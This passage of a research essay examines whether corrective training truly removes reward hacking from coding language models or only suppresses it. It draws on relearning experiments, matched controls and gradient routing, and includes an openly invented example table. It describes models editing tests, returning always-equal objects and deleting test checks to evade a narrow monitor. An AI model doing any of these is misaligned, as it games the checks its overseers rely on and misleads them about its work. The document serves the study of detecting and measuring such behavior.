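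Even with no sampling, progress can depend heavily on the starting point. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options, one of which starts with a probability of 94%. When the best option started at 5% and the remaining one at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the best option started at 1% and the remaining one at 5%, the best option's probability fell at first, and the policy took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from an inferior option.

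Some of this slowness comes from the training rule. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) change the rule so that each sample's weight depends on both its advantage and how unlikely it was. They prove that for simple one-step problems, from some starting points near a poor option, the time to escape it under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio.

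A model can write many different honest programs and still almost never edit a test. Reinforcement learning would then have plenty of gradient, but all of it would come from differences in how well the honest programs work. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the gradient becomes small when the reward hardly varies across a model's own outputs, and considers near-deterministic outputs unlikely outside extreme cases. That is reasonable for outputs as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that a particular behavior, such as editing tests, almost never occurs.

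Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration Hacking* that, in the extreme case, all attempts at a task are identical, so a common method that scores them against one another gets no signal. They also found that supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered abilities that reinforcement learning had failed to bring out.

### When the reward teaches the hack afresh

Training that rewards hacking can also mislead in the other direction, by teaching the hack to a model that never had it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable rewards. Its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that the model can pass only by cheating. Models that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to hack. A test that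 uses such rewards therefore also needs a control model that was never trained to hack before the test.

Choosing a control takes care because many released models have already been through reinforcement learning and may have learned hacks there. *From Rebound to Remedy* avoids this problem by using two small models with no earlier reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains its controls in the same coding environment with the loopholes patched. The second design suits a developer better because the control can start from the same weights and get the same amount of coding training.

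Another result from Khursheed and colleagues suggests adding a second control. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models trained on the rules, although the gap had nearly closed by 120 steps. A model trained on all the rules except the one against causing harm was slowed about as much. Some slow relearning may therefore come from a lot of extra training of any kind. A developer can check for this with a model that had the same hack and then received a similar amount of training unrelated to the hack.

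Relearning times also vary for reasons unrelated to what a model retains. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and noted when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Runs that started with a higher hack rate did not reliably reach this point sooner. Allowing more attempts per problem or putting easy problems first could make it come sooner. Reaching it took 96.6% longer on average with four problem orders chosen to delay hacking than with four ordinary orders of the same problems.

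Repeated runs of the same recipe differed too. When Deng and colleagues used the median of five runs to predict the median of five others with identical settings, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. If a corrected model takes 20% longer than its control in a handful of runs, the difference could therefore be due to chance.

The choice of model family can matter as much. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models trained on these problems were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, though nobody had trained them to resist hacking. If a developer had corrected one of these models beforehand, its slow return to hacking would have looked like evidence that the correction had worked.

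### What experiments on reward hacking have measured

Most attempts to remove reward hacking report how often the model hacks afterward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured how fast the hacking returned. They trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on a reward with three known loopholes, one of which was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything the test compares it with. By step 180, about 40% of the model's solutions were hacks. They then switched to a complete set of tests without the loopholes, and the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

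After 80 steps of honest reward, Beigi and colleagues switched the exploitable reward back on. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps when the original model first learned it. Throughout, they also showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether weak tests would accept it, and why. The model continued to give clear answers to all three questions for about 73% of the solutions while its hacking nearly disappeared.

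This is good evidence that honest reward suppressed the hacking without removing it, but the comparison overstates how much of the head start came from the hack itself. The original model started its 164 steps with no prior reinforcement learning, while the corrected model had already trained for 260 steps on this kind of problem, and some of that training would help with any reward based on tests. A fairer control would be a model trained on honest reward for its first 260 steps and only then on the exploitable reward. The sevenfold difference could shrink with that control, but it would probably not vanish.

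The questions about hacked solutions measure a model's knowledge of hacking more than its tendency to hack. In a comparison of smaller models, a Llama model gave the clearest answers but hacked less than other models trained in the same way. A capable programmer can explain how to cheat a test without being inclined to do so, and removing that knowledge from a coding model would probably damage its ability to review code. Removal of reward hacking is therefore best understood as leaving the model with no head start in hacking over one that knows just as much about programming but was never rewarded for cheating.

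Beigi and colleagues also gave random rewards after step 180. The share of clear answers then drifted back toward its original level of about 15%, which had not happened under honest reward. They restored the exploitable reward only for the model trained with honest reward, so it is unknown whether random rewards would have slowed relearning.

A different approach keeps the hack in a part of the network that developers can delete. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of new weights to a model and used a monitor to look for hacks during training. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training on that attempt updated only one of the two sets, which the researchers deleted after training. On an arithmetic task that the model could cheat by rewriting the test, up to 38% of its attempts before the deletion were hacks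 of the flagged kind. After the deletion, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the model before this training.

This is a more plausible route to removal than punishing the behavior, since the developer discards the weights that learned it. But the evidence consists of hack rates, and one result doesn't look like removal alone. In a separate experiment with a larger model and example solutions, Ward and colleagues added a prompt that told the model to cheat. The treated model never did, while a model trained on data with every hack filtered out cheated on roughly 30% of tasks, about as often as the model before training. If the treatment had only removed the effects of the hacking examples, the treated model should also have cheated on about 30% of tasks. The result is tentative because each method had only one training run, but it suggests the treatment added a tendency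 not to cheat.

The same paper shows how a narrow measure can make hacking seem to disappear. When the researchers instead penalized every attempt that the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test with one that always passes, which was the only hack the monitor could detect. The model learned to delete one of the test's checks in about 26% of attempts, but the monitor would have detected no hacking.

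No published experiment appears to have run a relearning test for reward hacking on a model trained specifically to resist relearning it. The closest evidence comes from defenses, such as TAR, against other kinds of fine-tuning.

### A worked comparison

The made-up figures below show how such a test might come out. Each figure is the average number of supervised fine-tuning steps before a model edits tests on a quarter of new tasks. All three models start from the same weights. Two learned to edit tests and then received different corrective training, and the control had the same coding practice with test files it could not change.

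| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by ordinary training | 60 | 15 |
| Corrected and trained to resist relearning | 900 | 25 |
| Never-trained control | 600 | 150 |

At the higher rate, the resistance-trained model needs only a sixth of the control's steps to relearn reward hacking, so it has almost certainly kept some of what it had learned. The ordinarily corrected model needs a tenth of the control's steps at both rates, which clearly indicates suppression. Without the control, the resistance-trained model would seem to have had more of its reward hacking removed, because it relearns more slowly than the ordinarily corrected model at both rates.

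At the lower rate, a model that had lost the habit and had no obstacle to relearning it should take about 600 steps to do so. The resistance-trained model takes 900, and a developer who tested only at that rate might conclude that the habit was gone. If the extra 300 steps hold up over many runs, they already suggest an obstacle. The effect of the learning rate also suggests one, since the tenfold increase made the other two models four times faster and the resistance-trained model 36 times faster.

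If reward hacking were gone, the middle row would show roughly 600 and 150. Values of 900 and 400 would mean that the obstacle had held at both rates, and the developer would still not know whether reward hacking remained.

A tester can train on written examples of test editing even if the model never tries that hack itself, but the examples also teach the hack directly. This shortens every entry in the table and makes small head starts harder to see. Training on some kinds of hack and measuring others can reduce this effect. EleutherAI used this design and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models became more likely to use exploits that were not in the training examples. A model with no history of hacking may generalize in the same way, so this version of the test also needs the control.

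### When the tester is the developer

Research on open-weight models assumes an attacker who wants to restore the removed behavior. With reward hacking, the more likely threat is that the developer's next round of training uses a reward with an unnoticed loophole. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a model whose hack rate on a separate programming test was 3% after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning with an exploitable reward.

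Fine-tuning resistance is more useful when there is no attacker. No one is searching for the learning rate at which it fails, so a model that resists hacking under the developer's planned settings is safer in practice, whatever its weights still contain. The developer can also decide more easily how much fine-tuning to test, because they know roughly how long the next round will be and can test for longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes such a check. Models trained on easier problems hacked less after 400 steps, but this could have meant only that they were learning more slowly. Continuing every run to 800 steps hardly changed the hack rates.

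But settings do change between training rounds for ordinary reasons. A developer may buy more compute and sample more attempts per problem, or reorder the problems to speed up learning, and Deng and colleagues found that both changes can make hacking start earlier. A test at one planned setting therefore supports a claim only about that setting and very similar ones.

Even with no adversary, a developer needs adaptive tests to find out whether reward hacking is gone. Searching for a setting that brings it back is a way to measure how much of it the weights retain. Developers are well placed to do this because they have the earlier versions of the model and can train a matched control, which an outside tester usually cannot do.

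Developers, unlike outside testers, may also be tempted to choose a correction method by how well it resists fine-tuning. Suppose a developer tries twenty ways of correcting the model and keeps the one after which test editing returns most slowly under fine-tuning. This favors obstruction as much as removal, because both slow the return. Single-step adversarial training went wrong in a similar way, without anyone intending it. The developer can guard against this by reserving some learning rates, optimizers and kinds of data for testing the final model.

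### What a developer could claim

If a developer has only a low hack rate and slow relearning at a few settings, the evidence supports a claim about resistance, such as this one:

> The corrected model edited tests on fewer than 1% of tasks. Fine-tuning it on examples of test editing for 1,000 steps, at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, did not raise the rate above 5%.

A developer who wants to say more has to include the control and describe the search for better settings. The claim should also name the hack, since a model can give up one kind of cheating and take up another. With results to match, it could read:

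Each model was fine-tuned at forty settings, and the step counts here are from its fastest one. The corrected model needed 140 steps to edit tests on a quarter of new tasks. Five matched models never rewarded for editing tests needed between 120 and 170. Training on other kinds of hack increased test editing by similar amounts in the corrected and matched models. The corrected model therefore showed no head start in test editing, but these results do not cover other hacks.
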